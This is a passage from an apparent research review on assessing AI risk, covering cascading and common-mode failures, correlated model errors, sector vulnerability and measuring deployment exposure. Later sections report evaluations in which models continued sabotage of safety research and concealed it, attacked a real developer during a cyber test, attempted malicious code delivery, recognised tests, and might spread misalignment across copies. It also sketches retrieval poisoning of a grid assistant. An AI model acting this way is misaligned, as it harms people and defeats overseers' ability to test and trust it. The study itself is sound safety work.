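Three Mile Island had both properties. Four things failed. Three of them had failed before, and the fourth was a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of these failures, but together the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators' trained response made matters worse. More than half of the reactor core melted. Perrow concluded that a system with both properties will eventually have such an accident however hard people try to prevent it. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even though they are rare.

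Normal accident theory explains fewer disasters than its name suggests. Most accidents begin with the failure of a single component. Perrow considered the Bhopal chemical leak and the Chernobyl explosion avoidable because people had made large mistakes, and he took the same view of Fukushima in *Normal Accidents* (The Montreal Review).

A serious accident needs further conditions to become a catastrophe. After Bhopal, where between 4,000 and 10,000 people died, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as catastrophic. None became another Bhopal because other conditions were missing, such as the right wind or a crowd of people nearby without warning. In disaster research terms, the hazard occurred 17 times, but exposure or vulnerability was low.

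Several writers have applied Perrow's theory to AI. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), a report led by Google DeepMind, summarises Matthijs Maas's argument that AI systems are prone to normal accidents because they are opaque, they interact quickly, and their developers have goals besides safety. Remedies that follow from this argument include making models easier to interpret, keeping them out of some socially important functions, and limiting their autonomy or speed. Better interpretability would help operators understand a complex failure, while limiting speed would loosen the coupling and give them time to respond.

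Dietterich (2018) argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* that in high-risk uses, people and AI together must work as a high-reliability organisation. High-reliability theory holds that training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level can prevent most accidents. Perrow regarded it as a rival to his normal accident theory and cited Scott Sagan's study of accidents and near misses in the US nuclear defence system, which found that normal accident theory explained them better. Sagan's cases concern nuclear weapons, so they do not settle which theory fits AI.

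*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. Because the label "tightly coupled" explains little by itself, an assessor has to write down which systems use the model's output, what they do with it, and who could stop them.

### How one fault spreads

A local fault can spread widely through a cascade, in which one system passes it to the next. Thapa and colleagues give the example of an assistant that helps a grid operator diagnose incidents and plan maintenance. An attacker tampers with a document source that the assistant searches, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. The operator, who is tired, short of time and flooded with alarms, accepts it. The switching puts stress on neighbouring parts of the grid. Other tools then reuse the same false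 information, so engineers take longer to find out what is wrong.

This hypothetical scenario shows why putting a human between the assistant and the grid does not guarantee loose coupling. The coupling is loose if operators have an hour to check each recommendation and often reject one, but if they have 30 seconds and accept nearly everything, the assistant effectively controls the grid. An assessor could measure this by planting a few wrong recommendations in a training simulator and counting how many the operators catch.

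Small changes in coupling have large effects on long chains. Suppose a fault has to pass through three links to reach the public, and each link independently has a 50% chance of passing it on. The fault gets through 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If someone removes a manual check from each link and each link's chance rises to 90%, the fault gets through 73% of the time, even though the model is no less reliable than before.

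Thapa and colleagues point out that shared software, data and automated decisions can link systems that have no physical connection. A cascade may also occur without any faulty component. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) considers a future electricity grid in which many AI agents buy and sell power in response to changing prices. If thousands of agents charge batteries when the price falls, they may together cause a surge in demand even though each is doing what its owner wants.

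In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) draws on Perrow to distinguish risks of this kind from linear ones, where an assessor can trace a single path from cause to harm. Traditional risk management suits linear risks. For the others, Chin recommends methods such as systems-theoretic process analysis, which covers unsafe interactions between components as well as broken parts.

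### The same fault in many places

A fault can also affect many organisations from the start, because they use the same model. Thapa and colleagues call this common-mode risk. It requires no connection between the organisations, so an organisation can't prevent it by isolating its own network.

Suppose each of five hospitals in a city loses its records agent on 1% of nights and borrows staff from the others when that happens. If the failures are independent, all five lose their agents on the same night once in ten billion nights. If all five agents depend on one model and fail only when it fails, the hospitals lose them together on 1% of nights, or three or four times a year, and none has staff to lend.

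Buying models from different companies should help, but by how much depends on whether those models make different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this on three sets of data:

- answers from 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face
- answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a leaderboard from Stanford
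- ratings by 20 models of how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, 1,800 pairs in all, with human ratings for 450 of them

Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On Helm, where each question has three wrong options, the models agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with a third by chance. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

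Models from the same company agreed more often, as did models with the same underlying architecture. Even after the researchers allowed for these similarities, the more accurate two models were, the more often their errors matched. An organisation that buys the two best models on the market, one as a backup for the other, may therefore get less independence than it expects.

Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because some questions have one especially tempting wrong answer that people would choose too. A mistake in the answer key would also make good models appear to share an error when they were both right. The figures show that models' mistakes are far from independent, but a 60% match on exam questions does not mean that two models would fail together in a control room 60% of the time.

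*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a similar pattern in forecasts. Across 568 yes-or-no questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Part of this correlation comes from defining error as the forecast probability minus the outcome (0 or 1). Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any false belief.

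Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the 20% is not an error rate. But it does show that the decisions of 20 firms can be far from independent even when each firm is free to choose its own model.

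Shared errors also weaken a common safeguard, in which one model checks another's work. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade others, it overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would also have given. The inflation was greater for models from the same company as the grader.

### Which sectors experts consider vulnerable

Researchers have little direct evidence about which sectors depend on AI, so some have asked experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results of the MIT survey that treats exposure as part of vulnerability. In this Delphi study, experts answered anonymously, saw one another's ratings and reasons, and could then revise their answers. The 272 participants came from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025.

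MIT's web page *Vulnerability* presents ratings of how vulnerable 14 sectors are to each of 24 AI risks. Raters used a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely) and scored only the risks they knew about. Vulnerability combined exposure, meaning how much a sector uses and depends on AI, with sensitivity, meaning how much the hazard would harm the sector if it occurred. Because the rating already includes exposure, it cannot be used as the vulnerability term in a disaster risk formula that counts exposure separately. The page also uses "exposed" and "vulnerable" almost interchangeably.

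Experts considered these sectors especially vulnerable:

| Sector | Risks with high ratings |
|---|---|
| Information | Disinformation, loss of privacy |
| National security | Dangerous AI capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks |
| Finance and insurance | Fraud and scams, security flaws in AI systems, failures of AI systems |
| Health care | Loss of privacy, discrimination, overreliance and unsafe use |

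Experts generally gave lower ratings to hotels and restaurants, farming and manufacturing, and arts and entertainment. They agreed most about the highest- and lowest-rated sectors and much less about those in the middle.

The ratings have a serious gap for critical infrastructure. The study put utilities in one sector with transport, warehousing and shops, so power grids and shops get the same rating. A single score also doesn't show whether experts thought a sector used AI heavily or would suffer badly from a rare failure. Heavy use might call for a backup system, while the risk of a rare but damaging failure might call for keeping AI out. Some ratings also have little to do with a sector's own use of AI, since an army can be vulnerable to an enemy's AI-assisted cyberattack without using any AI itself.

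A sector can also be important to others without being very vulnerable itself. Experts rated the companies that supply computing power, cloud services and data as the least vulnerable group, with a median of 2 for most risks. Yet if one of these companies failed, many others could fail with it. The survey covered who would be harmed, but assessing dependence also requires knowing whose failure would harm others.

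Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts specialise in AI risk and may be more worried than other people, and that 79% came from Europe or North America. More fundamentally, no panel can judge from outside how long a particular water company could run without its model. Ratings can help a regulator decide where to look first, but the regulator still has to examine individual companies.

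### What large companies acknowledge

The same research group then examined whether companies publicly recognise the risks that experts associate with their sector. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) covers the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900. The researchers collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company. A language model flagged passages that acknowledged any of the 24 risks, and people checked every classification.

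Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risks. The estimate for the largest 1,000 is 62%, with a margin of about eight percentage points. Companies in more vulnerable sectors were somewhat more likely to acknowledge a risk. Among the largest 100, each extra point of vulnerability raised the chance by 7.4 percentage points. But companies in sectors that experts had rated extremely vulnerable to a risk still failed to mention that risk 77% of the time.

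Companies seldom mentioned the risks closest to dependence and coupling. Of the largest 100, six acknowledged the risk of overreliance on AI, and one acknowledged the risks of interacting AI systems, a category that includes cascading failures.

A company may manage a risk well without disclosing it, or disclose it and do nothing. The researchers invited companies to correct the record, but only 16 replied. The sector ratings also can't be applied to an individual company, which may use far less AI than its competitors. Still, the study shows that an outsider cannot use public documents to find out which large companies depend on AI for something critical.

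### What an assessor could measure

An assessor with access to an organisation could measure dependence more directly by first listing the functions that use a model. For each function, they would ask which company supplies the model and what would happen if it were unavailable for an hour, a day or a week. The hospital might manage without its overnight agent for an hour, but after a week thousands of medication lists could be out of date.

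The next quantity is the time it takes to detect a fault and stop it. Thapa and colleagues include this among five criteria for judging AI in critical infrastructure, under the name detection-to-containment latency. For a fault that spoils a steady share of a model's work, the damage grows in proportion to this time:

Faulty outputs = Runs per day × Fault rate × Days until someone stops the model

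If the hospital agent makes 3,000 updates a night and a faulty software change spoils 1% of them, the hospital has 30 wrong lists after one night and 120 after four. These errors are harder to detect than an outage, which everyone notices. A hospital that measures only how quickly it notices outages will therefore underestimate how long wrong lists could go unnoticed.

Recovery may take much longer than detection. Unless the hospital can tell which of the 12,000 updates from those four nights are wrong, staff have to check them all, which takes eight days at 1,500 a day, even though only 120 need correcting. Good logs could shorten recovery considerably, even if the agent were no more accurate.

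The assessor also needs to know whether a fallback exists and works. CISA, the US agency for cybersecurity and infrastructure, wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with security agencies from seven countries for the owners of systems that control physical equipment, such as dams and traffic signals. It warns that operators who rely on AI can lose the skills they need to run equipment safely without it. A written manual procedure is therefore weak evidence that a fallback works. A better test would be to switch the model off during a quiet shift and time how long staff take to do the work themselves.

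The guidance also describes coupling in rough terms. Predictive models typically work close to the machinery, for example by detecting faults in equipment, while language models typically work on business networks, sometimes with data exported from the control systems. At the end of 2025, most language models in these industries were probably not closely connected to the physical equipment, and an assessor would want to know when that changes.

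CISA and its partners advise operators to monitor their AI systems, build in failsafes and include AI in their incident response plans. An operator that followed this advice would produce much of the information an assessor needs, but the guidance is voluntary and the information would stay with the operator.

Financial authorities have gone further towards collecting data on dependence on AI. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Its 2025 report, *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector*, suggests indicators of how critical an AI service is, how concentrated its suppliers are and how easily a bank could replace it. Supplier concentration helps assess the risk of a shared fault, and ease of replacement helps assess whether a fallback exists.

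Few authorities collect such data yet. The FSB surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Many respondents asked financial firms whether they used AI from outside suppliers, but few asked how critical it was or collected data on whether AI was making firms' market decisions more alike. The FSB found that firms apparently made limited use of generative AI for critical functions at the time, but it also described authorities' monitoring as at an early stage.

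Adoption figures are easier to find. According to US Census Bureau data that Saeri and colleagues cite in their company study, the share of US companies with at least 250 employees that use AI rose from 33% in January 2026 to 42% in August. This measure counts a company that drafts advertisements with AI the same as one that runs a pumping station with it. There appears to be no public data on how many critical functions would stop if a particular model failed, or on how long operators take to detect such a failure or recover from it. Some of this information may be hard for even the operators to get, since a bank that buys software from five suppliers may not know that all five use the same model.

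## How a model's behaviour changes with its setting

Multiplying a failure rate by a number of runs assumes that the rate stays the same when a model moves from testing into use. Suppose a developer finds that the hospital's model confuses two patients in one of every 1,000 test questions. The overnight agent works through long records unsupervised, and its rate could be ten times higher or lower. If longer tasks or write access change the rate, the hospital cannot estimate its risk by multiplying the developer's test rate by its own exposure figures.

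The definition of propensity allows behaviour to change with the setting, because it covers only behaviour under stated conditions. The important questions are how strongly those conditions affect the rate of the behaviour, and whether any stable tendency remains once evaluators have accounted for them.

### One model, many rates

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues gave each model a position on a scale and hoped it would hold outside the test, but a system prompt was enough to move most models along the scale. *Propensity Inference*, by Järviniemi and colleagues, focuses more on what changes the rate of a behaviour than on the rate itself.

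The rate at which a model misbehaves in a single scenario is hard to interpret. Suppose evaluators design a scenario to provoke a model into resisting shutdown, and the model resists. It may have a general tendency to preserve itself, or the scenario may be so contrived that a similar one could provoke almost any behaviour. If the evaluators remove the threat of shutdown and the model takes the same actions just as often, self-preservation is a poor explanation.

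They varied 12 features of their simulated work settings independently and collected more than 600,000 runs. Six of the features were strategic, meaning that they should matter to a system pursuing goals of its own, such as a threat to replace it or a sign that people would review its actions. The other six included the date and the amount of irrelevant text. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression:

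P(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + c₁ + c₂ + … + c₁₂)))

Here b is a starting value for each pair of model and setting, and each c is the amount that one feature adds or subtracts. In this formula, each feature multiplies the odds of misbehaviour by a fixed factor. Doubling the odds raises a 1% rate of misbehaviour to about 2%, but a 33% rate to 50%. The same change to a system prompt could therefore be negligible in one deployment and serious in another.

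The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, telling it to avoid actions people would disapprove of, and telling it to act independently or to consult someone. Strategic and non-strategic features explained about equal amounts of the behaviour. More capable models tended to react more strongly to a conflict of goals, though individual models varied widely.

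Several of these features are instructions that a deployer writes. Two hospitals could give the same model identical tools and still get different rates of misbehaviour because one told it to finish every update without asking for help. The sizes of the effects may not carry over exactly to real deployments, since all the settings were simulated and the researchers had reworked them until misbehaviour appeared. To limit this bias, they tested their revisions on random combinations of features and randomly chosen models.

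### A fresh task and one already under way

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found that a model's rate of sabotage also depends on what has happened earlier in a task. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests of four Claude models as research agents inside an AI company, using 297 scenarios. Some runs began with a fresh task, while others began with a record of earlier work that showed an attempt at sabotage already under way. In the second kind, the evaluators tested whether the model corrected the problem or actively continued the sabotage.

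| Model | Sabotage in a fresh task | Sabotage continued in a task under way |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | None found | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None found | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | None found | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | None found | 0% |

Mythos Preview was also more likely to hide what it was doing. In cases where the earlier record contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless 65% of the time, compared with 5% to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI does not know what causes the difference.

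Mythos Preview's rates of zero on fresh tasks and 7% on half-finished sabotage are both correct, and which one is relevant depends on the deployment. UK AISI considers fresh tasks the more direct evidence, because a model may never encounter half-finished sabotage. But if a company lets several models work on the same project, one model may take over another's work. To use the 7% rate, an assessor would have to find out how often that happens and how often the inherited work already contains sabotage.

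Models can also behave differently when they answer a question than when they work on a task. One example comes from the investigation of Mythos 5's unauthorised actions during UK AISI's July 2026 cybersecurity test. In the most serious case, the model tried to attack a software developer who had nothing to do with the exercise, and described this person as simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in a simulation, adding as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the developer was real.

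With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise. But when it resumed the task with all 16 additions present, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. Adding an explicit instruction not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Most of the other models compared also attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person. For some of them, the gap between answers and actions was smaller or absent when the question was only whether the developer was real. These results support Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's doubts about using questionnaires to judge agents.

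The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated security exercises to see how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also analysed the models' written reasoning from the remaining runs to learn why the models stopped.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for stopping |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
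| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but probably for different reasons. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. GPT-5.5's rate might therefore rise in a deployment with fewer obstacles, even if the model stayed the same. This is the clearest sign that propensity and access are not independent, because a rate measured under tight restrictions can partly reflect those restrictions. However, the evidence covers only cybersecurity exercises, and a model's written reasoning may not reveal its actual reasons.

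### Models that recognise a test

A test is itself a setting, and many models can recognise one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model to classify every record, using the questions that worked best for that model. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

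The result depends partly on which model produced the records. Every judge rated records of real use as more natural when Claude models had produced them, and the producing model accounted for 11.25% of the variation in the ratings. Li and colleagues correct for some of this. They measure only whether a model can recognise a test when asked, so a high score does not mean that the model looks for signs of a test while working or changes its behaviour when it finds them.

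Evaluators often search a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but these remarks are an unreliable guide to whether the model recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites UK AISI results for two successive Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified tests 12.5% of the time and Opus 4.6 45.5% of the time, yet the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. An evaluator who counted only unprompted remarks would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of tests.

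In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal activity of six open-weight models. In every model, some pattern of activity separated test questions from ordinary conversations better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's replies contained no sign that it suspected a test, and the pattern barely predicted which replies contained such a sign (correlation below 0.19). The pattern may partly reflect differences in style between test questions and casual chat, so it does not prove that the models had concluded they were being tested.

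Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, one group changed the rate of covert actions by adding or removing thoughts about being tested, while another found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight models. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more.

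A model's recognition that it is being tested can distort the measured rate of misbehaviour in either direction. The rate will be too low if the model suspects a test of its behaviour and behaves better than it would in use. But a model may also take risks it would otherwise avoid because it believes its surroundings are simulated, which makes the rate too high.

Both problems affect the results of the 100 security exercises. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning included a statement that its tool outputs were fabricated, so its 32% may be higher than its rate on the real internet would be. The possibility of an alignment test came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in those of later Claude models. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the drop from 60% to 1% or less is due to better behaviour and how much to better recognition of tests.

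They still advise evaluators not to dismiss misbehaviour on the grounds that a model said it was in a simulation. Mythos 5 said this about a real person and gave poor reasons. OpenAI has found such statements in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic, so a model can mistake real work for a simulation.

Some tests are already no longer useful because models recognise them as tests. Heidari and colleagues cite a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model's output mentioned being tested so often. Counting violations more precisely would not have helped, because the rate would still have applied to situations that look like tests, and deployment usually doesn't look like a test.

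### Changes after deployment begins

Some behaviour appears only when people start using a model for long-running tasks on connected systems. According to Verma and Tkeshelashvili's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026), Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before allowing wider internal use of agents based on Mythos Preview. The most worrying behaviour emerged only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. Anthropic had found such long-running tasks hard to test in so short a period.

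In about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests before release, Anthropic's tools for reading the model's internal activity suggested that Mythos Preview was privately considering whether it was being tested. Verma and Tkeshelashvili conclude that control should depend more on gradual release, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. However, nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier versions of the model, and Anthropic considered the final version greatly improved.

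A model's tendencies could also change during a deployment. In Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, Alex Mallen argues that a model that mostly has good aims might adopt harmful ones in a few unusual situations, and that those aims could then spread to other running copies. Mallen considers this the most plausible near-term way for a model to end up working consistently against the people who run it.

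Tests before release could easily miss the beginning of such a process. The situations that trigger it may be rare and may arise only when a model has ambitious real tasks and more access than evaluators gave it. Tests could miss the problem even if the model did not deceive its evaluators, because the problem would not exist yet when they tested the model.

Mallen thinks the danger is "quite unlikely right now", because current models are unreliable and are poor at acting unnoticed and planning far ahead. Mallen agrees with Anthropic's assessment that the risk from Mythos Preview was low for these reasons. The closest real case is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself "MechaHitler" on the social network X. The episode shows that an odd trait can spread through a deployment, but Grok's behaviour was conspicuous and it had no evident long-term plan.

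The argument is a forecast about more capable models, with no measured rate. It matters in practice because companies' risk reports often treat a model's tendencies at release as fixed. According to Redwood Research, Anthropic's report on Mythos discussed spread during deployment but did not use that discussion in its overall risk assessment, and other companies' reports did not explicitly address the problem. Earlier deployments without such spread are only weak reassurance, because the abilities that would make it possible are improving.

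If Mallen is right, exposure could affect a model's propensity as well as how much damage that propensity does. More runs would give a model more chances to encounter a rare triggering situation, and connections between copies would let one bad run influence others. The runs would then not be independent, but the simplest formula for the chance of at least one failure assumes that they are.

### How far test results carry over

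*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Three of the reviewers independently rated whether each study measured the intended property, covered its full range, and produced findings that would hold in real deployments. No study received a high rating on the last criterion, called external validity.

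They judged loss of control "weakly plausible" on this evidence. The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that the risk is small. They also warned that running a highly realistic test of the most dangerous properties may be irresponsible, because it would have to give a model the means to do serious harm. For those properties, evaluators may have to accept lower external validity.

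The review found that the evidence leaned slightly against models having situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances), because studies struggled to separate self-knowledge from memorised facts. Such reviews date quickly. This one covers models available up to mid-2025, and the newer models in *EvalDetectBench* recognised tests well above chance. The two findings are compatible, since recognising a test is only one part of situational awareness.

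Uuk and colleagues assess the eight properties one at a time, and acknowledge that they do not model how several of them would work together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out a similar weakness in tests that cover a system's parts separately. The hospital's model might reliably match medicines to a named patient, and its search tool might reliably find records by surname. They could still fail together if the tool returns two patients called Smith and the model assumes the first is the right one.

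### Stating the conditions an assessment covers

One remedy is to say in advance where a test result applies. Engineers of automated vehicles do this with an operational design domain, a description of the conditions in which a system should work. A car that drives safely on a motorway in clear weather may be unsafe in a city or in snow, so its domain might include only motorways in clear weather.

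Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, published by the security company Trail of Bits, extends the idea to AI in general. The assessment runs as follows:

1. Choose one application, because a general-purpose model needs a separate assessment for each intended use.
2. Describe the conditions of use in five categories: the field of application, the people involved, the components and interfaces through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the assets at stake.
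3. Go through every category to look for hazards, including those that nobody expected to matter.
4. Rate each hazard's severity and likelihood, and combine the ratings into a risk index.

For the hospital agent, the domain might include adult wards, medication lists and records in English. If the hospital opened a children's ward, where doses depend on weight, the old assessment would not cover it. Khlaaf compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against specific requirements rather than certifying a generic vehicle for every purpose.

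The method would reveal many of the gaps between a test and a deployment before anyone relied on the test. It helps less with judging the size of the risk, because Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihood to later work. The five categories also don't record how many people use a system or how often it runs, though an assessor could add this. And writing down a system's domain doesn't confine the system to it. A hospital can block access to the children's records, but the users of a general chatbot can ask it about almost anything.

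*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) proposes a related document, an "evaluation contract", which sets out how a measurement supports a claim about a deployed system. The proposal came from problems with comparing automated vehicles. Such a comparison can fail if the recorded event doesn't represent the ability in question, nobody defined the opportunities for the event to occur, the vehicles operated in different conditions, or their operators produced the data differently.

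The same problems would arise if two hospitals compared their agents. One might count patient mix-ups per update, while the other counted them per patient and included only those that reached a nurse. A contract would require both hospitals to define what counts as a mix-up and as an opportunity for one before comparing their numbers. It would not supply missing data or remove differences between their patients.

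### Testing with people and in the field

A second remedy is to test a system with the people who use it. In 2023 Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a sociotechnical evaluation with three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. At the hospital, a capability test could count the agent's mix-ups in sample records. A human-interaction test could measure how many of them pharmacists catch, and a study of systemic impact could examine whether staff gradually lose the skill to keep the lists themselves.

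Weidinger and colleagues surveyed existing safety evaluations and found that most covered only the capability layer of their scheme. The other layers are slower and more expensive to study, and systemic effects may take years to appear, by which time the developer will probably have replaced the model.

In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a test programme based on a similar idea, called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA). ARIA combines three kinds of test on the same application. Model testing checks whether the application does what its developer says. In red-teaming, people try to make it break its rules. In field testing, people use it under more ordinary conditions, and assessors study what happens.

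Using all three on one application helps to distinguish possible failures from those that occur in normal use. If red-teamers can make a chatbot reveal protected information but ordinary users never do, the developer has a security problem that may seldom affect those users. ARIA's pilot used deliberately low-stakes scenarios, such as a chatbot that had to discuss television programmes without revealing their plots. This is a safe way to develop the method, but people chatting about television have less reason to push a system than customers who want a refund. Field tests are also usually too small to reveal rare failures.

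### Replaying real use before release

Developers can also test models under conditions that resemble real use. OpenAI's deployment simulation does this on a large scale by having a new model continue users' earlier conversations. Williams and colleagues sample the conversations evenly instead of choosing difficult ones, and search the new replies for both known and unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. They fix their predictions before they look at real traffic from the new model, so that they can measure how wrong the predictions were.

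OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that its predicted rates had a median error of a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical prediction would have been about 15 or 7. For kinds of prohibited content whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted 92% of the time whether the rate would rise or fall, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts that had caused trouble before.

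The models also had difficulty telling the simulation from real use. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, but it classified at least 98.9% of the examples in each group of conventional tests as tests. The conventional tests were recognisable by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a particular file.

Agents are harder to simulate because their tools depend on files and websites that keep changing, and an untested model could do damage with live tools. Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, examples of past responses and read-only access to some services. A third model then tried to pick the real record from a pair. It mistook the simulated record for the real one 49.5% of the time, close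 to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulating model didn't have the extra information, that rate was 11.6%.

This agent simulation used about 120,000 records of coding work by OpenAI's employees, so it is unclear how well the method would work for a hospital or a bank. The main study of ChatGPT left out business customers, developers who connect through the API, and conversations with attached files. There were technical and privacy reasons for these exclusions, but they remove many of the deployments in which a model has the most access. OpenAI also says that its experiments could not measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

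Outside auditors seldom have a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, the public collection of older ChatGPT conversations. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which is still small enough to distinguish common problems from rare ones. An auditor who used these conversations to test another company's model would also have to deal with traces of the original model. Li and colleagues regenerated the last nine messages of a conversation and found that it still carried recognisable traces of the model family that had first produced it.

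Companies that deploy agents can run similar tests on a smaller scale. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how the digital bank Nubank simulates customer service conversations before letting a new agent talk to customers. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes. The tests caught failed tool calls and a faulty configuration that would have prevented tools from working at all.

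For safety, Nubank's simulation replaces every tool that could make changes with a stand-in that returns plausible answers. The tests can therefore show that an agent asked for the wrong transfer, but not how the bank's systems would have handled the request, how delays would have affected it, or how the change would have affected the next conversation. For this reason, Nubank follows the simulation with live evaluation.

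Past conversations are least informative when a deployer expands a model's access. Williams and colleagues caution that their results do not show how well the method works after a sudden change in affordances. If the hospital replayed a year of its chat assistant's conversations, it would learn how a new model answers staff questions, but very little about what that model would do with write access to patient records.

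## Combining propensity and exposure in a risk estimate

An assessor can estimate expected harm by combining a model's failure rate in realistic tests with how often the model runs, what it can reach and what depends on it. Most mistakes come from multiplying numbers that describe different settings, or scores that can't be meaningfully multiplied.

### Four terms and two deployments

For a fixed period, such as a year, the estimate is

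Expected loss = Runs × Rate × Share harmful × Loss per case

The rate is the share of runs in which the model shows the behaviour, under conditions like those of the deployment. The share harmful is the proportion of those cases in which the model's access lets the behaviour do damage. The loss per case is the average damage in those harmful cases, and it depends largely on what relies on the model. Each term has to apply to exactly the cases that the previous term counts. If the share harmful already allows for a pharmacist who catches half of a hospital agent's mix-ups, the loss per case should be the average for mix-ups that nobody caught.

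Consider two invented deployments. Model A drafts replies to customers and can do little else, while Model B is an agent that makes payments.

| | Model A (invented) | Model B (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a year | 1 million | 10 million |
| Rate of the behaviour | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Cases of the behaviour | 100 | 10 |
| Share harmful | 1% | 50% |
| Harmful cases | 1 | 5 |
| Loss per case | $1,000 | $100,000 |
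| Expected loss a year | $1,000 | $500,000 |

Model B misbehaves 100 times less often per run, yet its expected loss is 500 times larger. It runs ten times as often, its misbehaviour is 50 times as likely to do damage, and each harmful case costs 100 times as much. Together these differences would make its expected loss 50,000 times larger, but its lower propensity reduces that to 500. Model B's expected loss is also higher per run (5 cents, compared with a tenth of a cent), so volume alone doesn't explain the result.

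The company that runs Model B can use the same calculation to compare remedies. Training that halves the rate would save $250,000 a year. If staff had to approve unusual payments and only 1% of cases then did damage, the expected loss would fall to $10,000, but the company would have to subtract the cost of their time from the saving.

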